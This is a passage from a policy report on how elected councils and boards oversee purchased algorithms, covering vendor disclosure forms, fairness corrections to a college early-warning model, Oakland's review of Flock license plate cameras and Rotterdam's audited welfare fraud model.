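Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. Vendors disclose more once they trust a buyer, and a vague answer shows staff what to ask about next. One vendor, for example, wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process." Staff can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the software. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but in good faith because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha." In TechBetter's *New research*, one of the study's authors argues that such documents are for building trust, not for assessing quality. The study advises the coalition not to certify products based on their forms alone, and advises governments to add audits, trials and tests of their own.

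The researchers volunteered at the coalition's meetings and worked with its leaders, which let them observe closely and may have made them sympathetic to the form. The vendors they studied had all chosen to take part, so vendors in general probably disclose less.

The argument works for a city with a privacy specialist who will follow up on a vendor's first answers. A small school district with nobody to do this has only those first answers. The follow-up also takes place between staff and the vendor, without the board, and staff who have worked to make a vendor feel safe may be reluctant to repeat its worst answers at a public meeting. A board can reduce that problem by requiring staff to attach the follow-up questions and replies to the contract.

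A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would give buyers more leverage than a voluntary form, but it would do little about vague answers. Kuehnert and colleagues warn policymakers against relying on open-ended questions even when vendors must answer them. A state could instead specify the form of the answer, for example the number of errors in every 100 cases with a description of the test.

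### Purchases that skip the form

Staff can get a FactSheet only if they know about a purchase in time to ask for one. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities get most of their AI without a full competitive purchase, in which a city publishes its requirements, vendors send proposals and a committee scores them.

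Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card or sign up for free ones. One city paid $5 for a trial of generative AI. Companies and universities also donated systems, and the researchers cite the predictive policing software that Palantir gave to New Orleans. Staff joined contracts that other governments had already signed, usually without renegotiating the terms. Vendors added AI to products that cities already had, as San Diego's schools found. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues there said it had.

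One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but several could not turn off new AI features in software they depended on. Some vendors refused to break down accuracy by demographic group. A privacy specialist whose office did get performance figures asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

In one of the seven cities, the council had passed a policy requiring a review of every AI purchase. A vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. The policy did not allow that answer, and she turned the product down. She said the council's vote gave her "some leverage" with colleagues and vendors. In cities where reviewers had no such authority, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

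This is one employee's account, from a group of cities that the researchers reached largely through their own contacts. But any lay body could do what the council did. It decided beforehand to refuse the contract to any vendor who would not answer, and it did not have to judge the model to do so.

### What has changed since 2024

The coalition had just over 150 member agencies when it launched in March 2024. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that it had more than 900 by April 2026, and that San José's city council had voted unanimously to let it become an independent nonprofit. At least one of the seven cities has adopted a formal AI policy since its interviews. Federal support has weakened. Several of the employees had borrowed ideas from the Biden administration's rules on federal AI purchases, which the Trump administration revoked in January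 2025.

Portland's school board has begun to close one of the routes that Johnson and colleagues described, with a rule that covers generative AI contracts of any price. Joint buying has also grown. By August 2025, members of the GovAI Coalition had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which other agencies can use.

An early plan for the GovAI Coalition's vendor registry would have let agencies report the products they had used and review them. These reviews would be more informative than a vendor's description of itself. In 2026 Kuehnert and colleagues were still recommending that the coalition explore ways for governments to share their experience as buyers, so that part of the plan has probably not gone far.

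### Correcting a system from the outside

A buyer that cannot see inside a system can still study its results. Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will not finish their programs, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor controls the model, so a college that thinks the predictions are unfair can usually only adjust them afterwards. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested how well such adjustments work.

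The researchers used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the system the college had bought, so they built a substitute model of the same general type and trained it on half the records. They then treated it as a customer would have to, without looking inside it or changing it, and applied six published corrections to its predictions. One correction also used the college's own student data to build a second model. They measured the results on 42,138 records they had not used to train the first model.

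Here, a miss is a student who will not finish but is not flagged, so no adviser calls. A false alarm is a student who is flagged but would have finished anyway, which takes up an adviser's time and may make the student feel singled out. The researchers call misses "false positives" because "positive" in their paper means predicted to succeed. For a weapon scanner, a false positive is a false alarm. Anyone comparing two vendors' rates needs to know what each one counts as positive.

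Equal opportunity, a common measure of fairness, compares how often the system was right about the students who finished in each group. Before any correction, the system was right about 96.6 percent of the women who finished and 93.1 percent of the men, a gap of 3.5 points. One correction cut the gap to 0.3 points, and a dashboard that tracked the gap would have shown the problem as nearly solved.

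The correction did this by changing 4,842 predictions, nearly all from "at risk" to "on track." Among students who did not finish, the share the system missed rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. The measure does not reflect this harm because it counts only students who finish, so a system that never flagged anyone would score as perfectly fair.

Other corrections moved errors from one group to another. The table gives results for domestic and international students before correction and after three of the six corrections, calculated from the paper's figures. Each cell lists the domestic percentage first, then the international one.

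| Version | Students flagged | Non-finishers missed | Finishers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24 / 8 | 44 / 56 | 8 / 2 |
| Equal shares | 53 / 56 | 16 / 9 | 37 / 50 |
| Borderline cases relabeled | 29 / 8 | 38 / 58 | 12 / 2 |
| Second model | 24 / 4 | 44 / 77 | 8 / 1 |

The equal-shares correction sets a separate cutoff for each group so that the system predicts success for about half of each. This almost eliminated the gap in how often it flagged the two groups. Before the correction, domestic students who would have finished were four times as likely as international ones to be flagged by mistake, but afterward the international students were more likely to be. The system missed far fewer students in both groups, but only because it flagged more than half of all students. The researchers estimate that a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have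 to assign each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

No correction can satisfy every measure of fairness when groups finish at different rates. Suppose 90 of every 100 students in one group will finish and 60 of every 100 in another. A flawless system would flag ten in the first group and 40 in the second, which looks unequal. To flag 25 in each, it would have to flag 15 students in the first group who would finish and miss 15 in the second who would not. Mathematicians have proved the general result, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters. Because that choice depends on values, it is better for an elected board to make it than to leave it to a vendor's default settings.

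### Why two corrections helped the wrong group

The last two corrections in the table favor a disadvantaged group, which someone has to specify. The researchers set both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, which was international students, at 42 percent of the records. But the system already predicted success for 92 percent of international students and only 76 percent of domestic students.

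The relabeling correction marks students with scores near the cutoff "on track" if they belong to the smaller group and the rest "at risk". It widened the gap between the two groups' predicted success from 16 points to 21. The correction that uses a second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap to 20 points.

Being ahead on this measure does not help a struggling student. The second-model correction raised the share of international non-finishers the system missed from 56 to 77 percent, so it flagged fewer of the students who most needed a call from an adviser.

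The researchers then set both corrections to favor whichever group had the lower predicted success. Relabeling narrowed the gap to about nine points, though it missed more domestic students who did not finish. The other correction changed nothing. The researchers add that low predicted success does not prove a group is disadvantaged either, and that a college would have to decide that with its students and staff. A board member could have caught the original mistake without any statistics by asking which group the correction was meant to help, and why.

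The exact percentages apply only to the substitute system at one college, and the researchers could not check how closely it matched the real one. The college also counts students who transfer out as not finishing, so some of the "misses" probably needed no help. A real vendor might choose the favored group more sensibly. But the weakness of the equal opportunity measure follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any early warning system.

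### Education companies that do not mention their AI

Forms and dashboards are designed for buyers who already know that a product contains AI. In *We'll Fix It Later*, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) scored the public policy pages of 48 education platforms, mostly American and Indian, to check how easily a buyer could find this out. Sixteen platforms disclosed nothing meaningful about AI, although their products had visible AI features. Another 21 made only generic statements, for instance about personalization. Only 11 named the AI and explained how it used data or made decisions.

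The researchers read only pages within two clicks of a company's homepage, so they may have missed explanations of AI in contracts or behind a login. They chose prominent platforms, which do not represent the whole market. The two scorers also agreed less often about AI than about most other topics because the wording was ambiguous. A school employee checking a product before a purchase would face the same ambiguity.

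The American school platforms scored well on children's consent, which federal law covers, but had no similar lead on AI. Nair and Greenstadt conclude that rules improve disclosure on the subjects they cover but do not make companies more open in general, so a strong privacy record is no sign that a company is open about its AI. One former startup founder told the researchers that some companies skip the district office and ask individual schools for data.

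### What the evidence implies for elected members

None of these researchers studied elected members. Kuehnert and colleagues used expert scorers, partly because purchasing staff may not be able to judge technical claims. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees, and McConvey and colleagues ran an experiment on records.

If two specialists could not find a test result on a form, a board member with 20 hours a month will not find it either. Members may be worse off than staff, because they usually see a summary that staff wrote instead of the form.

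It is less certain how members would handle better information. They know less statistics than a city's privacy specialist, who was unsure what to make of a vendor's figures. But staff have to compare products, while members have to decide whether a certain number of mistakes, falling on certain people, is acceptable in their town. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that she did not care about the programming and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" Members can ask that too, and they can ask whom the system fails.

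### A one-page report for members

The FactSheet has no questions about price, results in the buyer's own buildings, other customers' experience or how to end the contract. A lay body needs all of these before it votes. One page could hold them if staff wrote it for that purpose:

- What members are voting on, what it costs now and at renewal, and the last date by which the body can refuse without disrupting a service.
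- What the system does to a person, such as "flags first-semester students, whom an adviser then phones."
- Misses and false alarms as numbers out of 100, for each group that members have asked about, with the number of people behind each figure. If nobody has measured them, the entry is "not known."
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and which version they tested.
- Any question the vendor declined to answer, with its reason.
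- What another customer reports, chosen by staff and not by the vendor.
- AI features that the vendor has added or changed since the last report.
- The result that would lead the body to end the contract, the cost of leaving, and the date of the next report.

For the Ontario system, the third entry might read: "Among students who did not finish, the system failed to flag 44 of every 100 domestic students and 56 of every 100 international students. Among students who did finish, it wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 domestic students and 2 of every 100 international students." Board members could debate these error rates without knowing how the model works.

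The number of people matters here, as it did with San Diego's essays. The Ontario test set had only 42 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. Under one correction, the system's success rate for those of them who finished rose from 67 to 72 percent because its prediction changed for one student.

Nair and Greenstadt propose a companion page on data, which the company would complete before it launches a feature. The page would list what data the product collects, which other companies receive it, whether anyone keeps it or trains a model on it, what the software decides automatically, and who responds to a breach. Knowing which other companies received the data would have helped families in Los Angeles.

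The vendor should be able to correct mistakes on the members' page but not write it, or the page will become another FactSheet. Staff who want the product have some of the same incentives, so whoever ran the test should supply the error figures directly. A district would have to reserve these pages for high-risk systems, such as those that grade, rank or flag people. Before settling on a format, the board could give a draft to a few members and ask how many students the system misses. If they can't say, staff need to rewrite the page.

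## Oakland: a privacy commission and the camera contract

The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, is a permanent group of volunteers who review the city's surveillance technology before the elected council votes on it. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan to expand a network of cameras that read license plates. The council approved the plan 7–1 in December. Eight months later the city had still not signed the contract.

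### How the commission began

In 2013 the council backed the Domain Awareness Center, a control room where staff would watch feeds from cameras and sensors at the port and across the city. Residents protested, and in March 2014 the council limited the center to the port. A temporary citizens' committee wrote privacy rules for what remained and recommended a permanent privacy commission, which the council created in 2016. Two years later the council passed an ordinance that gave the commission a formal role in approving new surveillance technology.

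The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. The council wanted members with backgrounds in fields such as privacy law, policing, auditing and software, so the commission has more expertise than a typical school board. Five members make a quorum.

A department that wants a surveillance technology first writes an impact report on what the technology does, what it costs and how it could harm people's privacy or rights. It also writes a use policy that sets out who may use the technology and for what purposes, how long they may keep the data, and who else may see it. The commission reviews both and makes a recommendation. The council then votes and may ignore the recommendation.

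Every year after that, the department reports to the commission and then to the council on 11 topics, including data sharing, complaints, audits, breaches, results and cost. The commission must advise the council that the benefits outweigh the costs and civil rights are protected, that the city should stop using the technology, or that the policy needs changes. Approval need not take long. For example, the commission endorsed a policy for the police laboratory's DNA equipment on October 1, 2020, and the council adopted it two months later.

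### What the license plate cameras produced

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Software reads each license plate and alerts officers if it is on a "hot list" of plates that police are looking for. Oakland keeps every read for 30 days, with the time and place, so detectives can search for a car that nobody was looking for when it passed. The city's police began using the cameras in July 2024 and now have 290. The California Highway Patrol held the contract with Flock and let Oakland use the cameras under an agreement.

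Minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2023) show that when commissioners discussed plate readers in October 2023, a city official assured them that state law kept federal agencies from searching the system. Henry Gage, the vice chair, described the commission's job as helping to write the policy and then giving police a chance to prove that the cameras worked. He expected the annual report and the system's auditing features to give a better idea of whether they did.

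The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 4 includes the police report on 2025, the first full year. The cameras made 638.7 million reads, or about 6,000 per camera per day. About one read in 580 set off an alert, and police credited the system with 162 arrests. Roughly 59 percent of the alerts were for stolen plates or stolen vehicles, and police had turned off notifications for both because they had too few officers to respond.

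Police gave no figure for false alarms, in which the software misreads a plate and flags an innocent driver. If only one alert in 1,000 were wrong, there would have been about 1,100 false alarms that year. Department policy already requires officers to check the plate by eye before they stop a car, so they could record each misread they find.

Police reported that the cameras had helped them recover 174 vehicles, but their breakdown by offense adds up to only 25, a discrepancy anyone can find by adding up the column. The other 149 may be mostly cars from "sideshows," illegal street gatherings where drivers perform stunts, because police also reported locating more than 140 of those and obtaining warrants to seize them. If so, police took most of the "recovered" vehicles from drivers rather than returning stolen cars to their owners.

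### The commission's recommendation and the council's vote

In 2025 police asked for their own two-year contract with Flock, worth $2.25 million. The contract would keep the 290 plate readers, add 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and let residents and businesses connect their own security cameras. Flock would store everything in one online database. The city's draft resolution waived competitive bidding. A use policy for the larger system was already on the commission's agenda in May.

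Police based their case for the cameras on crime figures and a shortage of officers. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reports that carjackings fell from 40 a month before July 2024 to 24 a month afterwards. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza called that drop the "actual measure" of success because police had been targeting carjackings. Flock said its cameras contributed to an 11 percent rise in the rate at which police solved violent crimes.

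These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Homicides fell too, from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025, and Oakland runs Ceasefire, a program that offers help to people involved in violence. A fairer test would compare Oakland's carjackings with those in similar cities that had no new cameras, but the commission had no staff to run one. The argument about officers was stronger, because Oakland had 509 and a study released by the council recommended 877.

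Commissioners doubted that the city could control who saw the data or that Flock would protect it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In October they voted to recommend against the use policy that police needed before they could add private cameras. Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards, citing a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at the commission and the council.

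On November 18 the council's public safety committee deadlocked 2–2 after more than three hours of discussion and public comment. Many people expected the plan to return to that committee with amendments, but the rules committee sent it straight to the full council. On December 16, another 145 members of the public spoke to the council. Charlene Wang, who had voted for the plan in committee, and Rowena Brown, who had voted against it, proposed stricter limits on sharing data out of state and five independent audits over the two years. Brown then voted yes. Janani Ramachandran called herself a skeptic of Flock but said "we really need this." Carroll Fife cast the only vote against.

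Urquiza told the council that the cameras had led to 98 arrests, 32 recovered vehicles and 29 recovered guns since July 2024, Local News Matters reported. The police report gives the same totals for the second half of 2024 alone. This was probably a mistake, since police had little reason to understate their results, but it meant the council voted on figures almost a year out of date.

### How federal agencies could reach the data

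California law forbids local police to share license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Opponents feared that immigration agents would get the data anyway, and that other states would use it to pursue people who came to California for abortions or gender-affirming care. Outside agencies could get the data in several ways, and a rule against one does not block the others.

One was through Flock itself, which halted its pilot programs with federal agencies in August 2025 after questions about them. In March 2026, staff at the City of Berkeley (2026) cited this decision and sharing settings that are now "restrictive-by-default" as reasons to trust the company. Both changes also show that cities had relied on looser arrangements before. Urquiza said that Oakland's contract would end automatically if Flock signed a data-sharing deal with a federal agency.

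A police department can also share its camera data too widely. Agencies outside California had direct access to the San Francisco police database, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Courthouse News reports that drivers suing Flock cite reports of more than 1.6 million searches by such agencies between August 2024 and February 2025. Berkeley police turned off a statewide search feature after finding that other agencies had used Berkeley's data for purposes the city prohibits.

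A third way requires only one officer with legitimate access, such as the highway patrol officer who searched Oakland's data to answer a federal request. Urquiza said that this broke state law, that the patrol had disciplined the officer and that he had seen nothing like it since. He also said a news report that Oakland's data had served the FBI and immigration agents was misleading or false, because his department had not shared the data directly. That distinction matters when assigning blame, but it makes no difference to the driver whose plate the officer looked up.

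Data can also pass through regional intelligence centers, where police forces pool information. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July 2 includes an item on allegations that two such centers used Flock data in violation of state law. One of them, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, was on Oakland's list of agencies with access in 2024 but not in 2025.

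Oakland's police also share information through CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records that holds the city's arrest reports and its records of traffic accidents and of people officers have stopped. In the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November 6, police reported that some FBI, Drug Enforcement Administration and Secret Service agents had CrimeTracer logins, as did police in Texas, Tennessee and other states. Police wrote that immigration and border agents could not see Oakland's data. Some federal agents already had authorized access to these records while the council was debating whether federal agents might reach the plate data.

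### What audit logs can and cannot reveal

Each time an officer searches the Flock system, it records the time, the user, the search terms and the reason the officer gave. A city can export one log of its own officers' searches and another of other agencies' searches of its cameras. Neither log takes technical knowledge to read, and the vendor cannot explain away an entry as easily as a claim about accuracy. Reporters used such records in San Francisco to find at least 19 searches by outside agencies marked as related to immigration enforcement.

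If the figure of 1.6 million searches is right, those 19 were about one in 84,000. A random sample of 59, which would probably reveal a common fault in an essay grader, would almost certainly have missed all of them. Finding rare misuse requires searching the whole log, which a computer can do in seconds by looking for words such as "immigration" or "ICE."

A keyword search of the log only catches people who write down what they are doing. Flock replaced the box for typing a reason with a list of choices in December 2024, and Oakland's officers must now pick an approved reason and enter a case or incident number. This stops vague entries, but an officer making a prohibited search now has to pick a permitted reason, so the log shows no violation. To catch that officer, an auditor has to look up the case number and check that the case exists and involved the car.

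Oakland's police audited a random sample of 500 of their officers' searches. They set aside four automatic entries and checked whether each of the rest included a case number and a type of crime. They found a case number in 98 percent and a type of crime in all of them, which is unsurprising because officers must choose a type of crime before they can search. They did not check whether the stated reasons were true or audit searches by the nearly 70 outside agencies with access.

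Police relied on a form in which each of those agencies had to promise to search only when it had a need and a right to know. They reasoned that "any searches the agency completes after signing" met the city's rules. By that logic, the highway patrol officer's search for a federal agency would have complied if the patrol had signed. To show there had been no data breach, police cited a compliance statement on Flock's security portal, much as Ontario's school boards had quoted PowerSchool's website.

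Outsiders could do a better audit if they had the logs. In 2025 Oakland's police received five public records requests that covered the logs, and they had fully answered one by April 2026.

### Cities that ended their contracts

Some cities decided to give up their cameras after checking their own logs. Mountain View, south of San Francisco, voted in February 2026 to end its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its camera data without the police department's knowledge. In El Cerrito, just north of Berkeley, a police audit found that several federal agencies had briefly had access, according to SFist (2026). By July 30 the city was arranging to remove all its cameras, as KTVU's *El Cerrito Flock cameras to be removed; flickering lights spotted* (2026) reports.

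Other cities acted on distrust rather than on a finding about their own data. The council in Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, rejected a replacement contract with a different company on September 8, 2026, and let its Flock contract lapse three days later. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that members worried about privacy and immigration enforcement. Fresno left Flock in November, joining dozens of cities and counties, according to *Fresno drops Flock. Who will they work with instead?* (Morano, 2026). Changing vendors does not stop an officer from searching on a federal agent's behalf.

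Not every local government left Flock. The supervisors of Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3–2 on June 30, 2026, to extend their contract. San Francisco's leaders still support the cameras, and the city tightened its rules in October. Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, points out that similar laws already existed and had not prevented the questionable searches.

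Advisory bodies can also help a council by asking when staff learned of a problem. Berkeley's police found the improper searches in July 2025, before they asked the council to buy more Flock cameras, according to a memo from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025). The memo urged the board to pay attention to the timing. To learn of such findings before it votes, a council can require staff to include the latest audit, with its date, in any request to buy or renew.

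### A contract that nobody signed

The council's December vote only authorized the city administrator to sign the contract. A local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer kept asking the police whether the city had signed, and as late as August 2026 they told him it had not. He described this in Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), and guessed that the police were still using the cameras under the highway patrol's arrangement. He had not seen the committee's leaders, who had supported the plan, raise the matter in public.

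Nobody has explained the delay. One theory is that the city is waiting for the result of a lawsuit. Hofer, who runs the advocacy group Secure Justice, sued the city over its license plate readers in 2021 and settled in 2024. In November 2025 he and the group sued again, asking a court to stop Oakland from using the cameras. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) lists allegations including illegal data sharing, breaches of the 2024 settlement and unlawful no-bid contracting.

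Because of the delay, police have not received the 40 new cameras they told the council they needed, and opponents have not received the safeguards that came with the contract. The five audits presumably have not begun. In March 2026 Berkeley's staff recommended a Flock contract with financial penalties for data breaches, modeled on penalties that Oakland's council had approved but that were not yet in force.

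Police did carry out part of the council's instructions without the contract. In April 2026 they wrote a stricter agreement for outside agencies and began sending it to them. They also revised their policy to ban the use of plate data for immigration enforcement and to require two approvals before a new agency gets access.

On June 4, eight months after its vote against the expansion, the commission considered the 2025 report and the revised policy. It voted 5–0 that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. The October vote concerned private cameras and a single database, so the two votes do not directly contradict each other. The draft minutes do not mention the 174 vehicles, the police department's audit of itself or the missing count of misreads. The commissioners asked for one addition to next year's report, an assessment of how well it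 had worked to share plate data with the staff who investigate illegal dumping. Four weeks later, the allegations about the intelligence networks were on their agenda.

### Late reports and rare refusals

The commission's records from 2025 and 2026 show that, in an ordinary year, reports under the ordinance can arrive late. The police department's CrimeTracer report for 2024 was dated May 12, 2025, and was still pending before the commission in November. A council that receives a report a year or more after the events it covers can do little about them.

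The commission rarely refuses to endorse an annual report. At its April and June 2026 meetings, it endorsed all ten it considered. The minutes record no discussion of four of them, including one on live-video transmitters that police had not used in 2025. The commission still found unanimously that the transmitters' benefits to the community outweighed their costs.

Reviews can be meaningful even when the approval rate is high. Departments may drop or rewrite weak proposals before a vote, and most of these reports covered equipment that the city had used for years. Commissioners also caught a request in the police department's CrimeTracer report to switch to a new vendor, Peregrine. Commissioner Issac Cheng moved to strike the request and to hold any new vendor to the existing policy, and the motion passed 5–1. San Diego's school board might have noticed its AI grader if someone had read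 its contracts as closely.

City staff have reasonable objections to the reporting requirements. The ordinance requires each report to identify the race of every person subject to the technology, unless the commission waives the rule. Police officers ran 204,750 CrimeTracer searches in 2024, and the department objected that it would have to examine tens of thousands of them one by one. It also asked for a waiver for the plate readers because the cameras cannot determine a driver's race. Reviewing a sample of the searches would address the first objection. For the plate readers, police could report the race of the 162 people they arrested, which would help show whom the system affects.

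The commission is also short of members. Two of its nine seats were vacant before the resignations in the fall of 2025, and by June 2026 only five commissioners remained. All five attended, but if one had been absent, the commission could not have acted on any report that night.

### San Diego's weaker ordinance

San Diego's city council created a Privacy Advisory Board and adopted a similar ordinance in 2022, then exempted some technologies from review. The board continued to meet, and six of its seven listed members attended in October 2025. A year later, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the city's Flock contract. This gave opponents of the contract a majority on the council, according to McWhinney (2026), *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*.

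Oakland, with the stronger ordinance, had approved its contract 7–1. Two cities are too few to measure the effect of an ordinance, and ten months of national controversy separated the two decisions. But an advisory process evidently does not decide whether a council refuses a product. Voters' fears, whether of carjackers or immigration agents, probably matter more.

### What the volunteers add

Oakland's council had better information than most councils. The ordinance made the policy public seven months before the vote, and it requires police to publish figures that anyone can check. The commission's vote also gave council members a reason to demand safeguards. Brown's move from no to yes suggests that her support depended on the amendments. More than 100 people, most of them opponents, had signed up to speak in November, so the commission was not solely responsible for the amendments, but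 they did address its objections about data sharing and trust in the vendor.

By Lupia's reasoning, the refusal was informative partly because the commission approves so often. Unlike Lockport's consultant, the volunteers had nothing to sell. Supporters of the cameras could fairly object that Hofer had sued the city over the same technology while serving on the commission. That is a reason to discount his vote, but even without his vote the plan would not have won a majority of the six.

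Of the five conditions of oversight, the ordinance mainly provides notice and follow-up, and the commission helps members understand what they are voting on. Neither provides information from outside the police department and the vendor. The commissioners read reports that police wrote about themselves and have no budget to test anything. The five audits could fill that gap if the commission chose the auditor and received the results directly. The city could also publish the log of outside searches every month, with plate numbers removed, so reporters and residents would not have to file requests and wait.

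The council can refuse the commission's advice, and it should keep that power because voters can remove council members but not commissioners. But when it overrules its own experts, it could at least be required to publish its reasons and answer each objection. The council also needs to know what happens after it votes. If the city administrator had been required to report any approved contract still unsigned after 90 days, the council would have had to discuss the missing audits in March 2026, instead of leaving a reporter to ask about them.

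## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: auditors and residents who examined welfare algorithms

Oakland's privacy commissioners had no budget to test what the police told them, but large Dutch cities give their elected councils an office with its own researchers, called a *rekenkamer*, or court of audit. In April 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit reported on a computer model that ranked people on welfare by how likely they were to be receiving money unlawfully, and by early 2022 the city had stopped using it. Amsterdam was building a similar model, Smart Check, with safeguards against the faults in Rotterdam's model. A group of welfare recipients and advocates told the city to abandon Smart Check in 2022. The city ran a pilot anyway, could not rule out discrimination, and dropped the model in November 2023.

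### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city regularly checks whether they still qualify. In 2016 it brought in the consultancy Accenture and a local university to help predict whose payments were unlawful. The city team's draft report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), describes a 2017 trial. Investigators checked 151 people with high risk scores, and the city ended the benefit or reclaimed money in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent in a control group of randomly chosen recipients. The team estimated that 3,000 checks a year on high scorers would save about €2 million.

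The random control group made this better evidence than Lockport or Utica had before buying their security systems. But about 60 of every 100 high scorers went through an investigation that had no other consequence for them, and the team's summary does not break them down by sex, age or origin.

Accenture praised the system as an example to other cities, according to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center. Rotterdam took over development in 2018, so from then on the city's own staff, rather than a vendor, knew more about the system than the council did.

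Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the version the city used in 2020 and 2021. The developers had trained it on past investigations, each labeled fraud or no fraud, with honest mistakes counted as fraud. The software built 500 decision trees from these cases. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. Each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, and the program combines the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

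The model used 315 inputs, such as age, gender, neighborhood, relationships, languages and caseworkers' impressions, including comments on physical appearance. Officials ranked recipients by score, treated the top 10 percent as high-risk and investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. A small error could cost someone part or all of their income.

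### What the court of audit found

The court of audit is independent of the city's executive, the mayor and aldermen, and reports to the elected council. Rotterdam's audit ordinance, published in the official gazette, Gemeenteblad (2021), normally gives the body under audit three weeks to say which recommendations it accepts. The body must give reasons for rejecting any, which Oakland's council does not have to do.

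Rekenkamer Rotterdam summarized its 2021 report in *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"). The auditors found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, no one with overall responsibility for them, and no check on whether they did better than the older way of working. In a case study of the welfare model, the auditors could not trace how staff had decided the ethical questions it raised. Recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their invitation to an interview. One input measured low literacy, which could stand in for a migrant background and bias the results. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, on the local-government news site Gemeente.nu, adds that the model was trained only on data about people the city had already chosen to reinvestigate, who were not representative of everyone on welfare.

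None of these findings required running the model. The auditors needed the list of inputs, the right to ask for documents and enough time to notice what was missing. In a 2021 letter, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten noted that the auditors had found no documentation of how the welfare model worked. A council member could have asked for that documentation at any time after 2017 and learned the same thing.

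### How use of the model ended

The executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but did not immediately stop using the model. Four days after the report came out, the union and the civil rights group urged the council to halt all such profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. They complained that the executive had accepted the criticism and moved on to other business.

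They also reminded members of a vote in July 2019 on SyRI, a national system that combined government records to pick out likely fraud. Although the council had the power to refuse SyRI and had been warned about its legality, a majority voted to keep using it in two Rotterdam neighborhoods. The mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped it anyway because he doubted it was legal, and less than a year later a court in The Hague agreed with him.

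Lighthouse Reports says Rotterdam suspended its welfare model in mid-2021. The city gives February 2022 as the end date in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the national public list of government algorithms. Both dates are earlier than the journalists' 2023 findings, which some later accounts credit with ending the system. By 2021 the city had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias. It then tried to design a better model and concluded that it could not build one that fitted its policy.

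The register entry also shows the limits of public lists. Staff wrote in it that the algorithm did not process age, but the city's internal evaluations, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, ranked age as by far the most important input. The entry may describe a version the city hoped to build, but a council member who relied on it would have been wrong about which input mattered most.

### The journalists' reconstruction

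Lighthouse Reports and WIRED examined the workings of the model in a way the auditors had not. Getting the material took nearly two years. Rotterdam released the code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the model itself, which no other agency the journalists approached had done. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but had accidentally left it, without names, in the code behind some charts.

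To measure the effect of a single characteristic, such as sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everybody changed to a man and one with everybody changed to a woman, and left all else the same. They scored both copies and counted how many people in each were above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as otherwise identical men, and people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the cutoff as a single Dutch man.

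The auditors had warned of a risk of bias, and the reconstruction measured it. It also showed how little the city gained from the model. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at finding irregularities than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some irregularity in 21 percent of cases, so the model would find one in about 32 percent, and about two of every three people it selected for investigation would have broken no rule. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, although age affected the model's scores more than anything else. The city's code contained a test for bias against certain groups, but the city confirmed it had not used the test.

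The journalists could not show that the model made more mistakes about women or migrants, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. A model might flag a group more often because people in that group break the rules more often, or because earlier investigators scrutinized them more closely. Rotterdam accepted the overall finding of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

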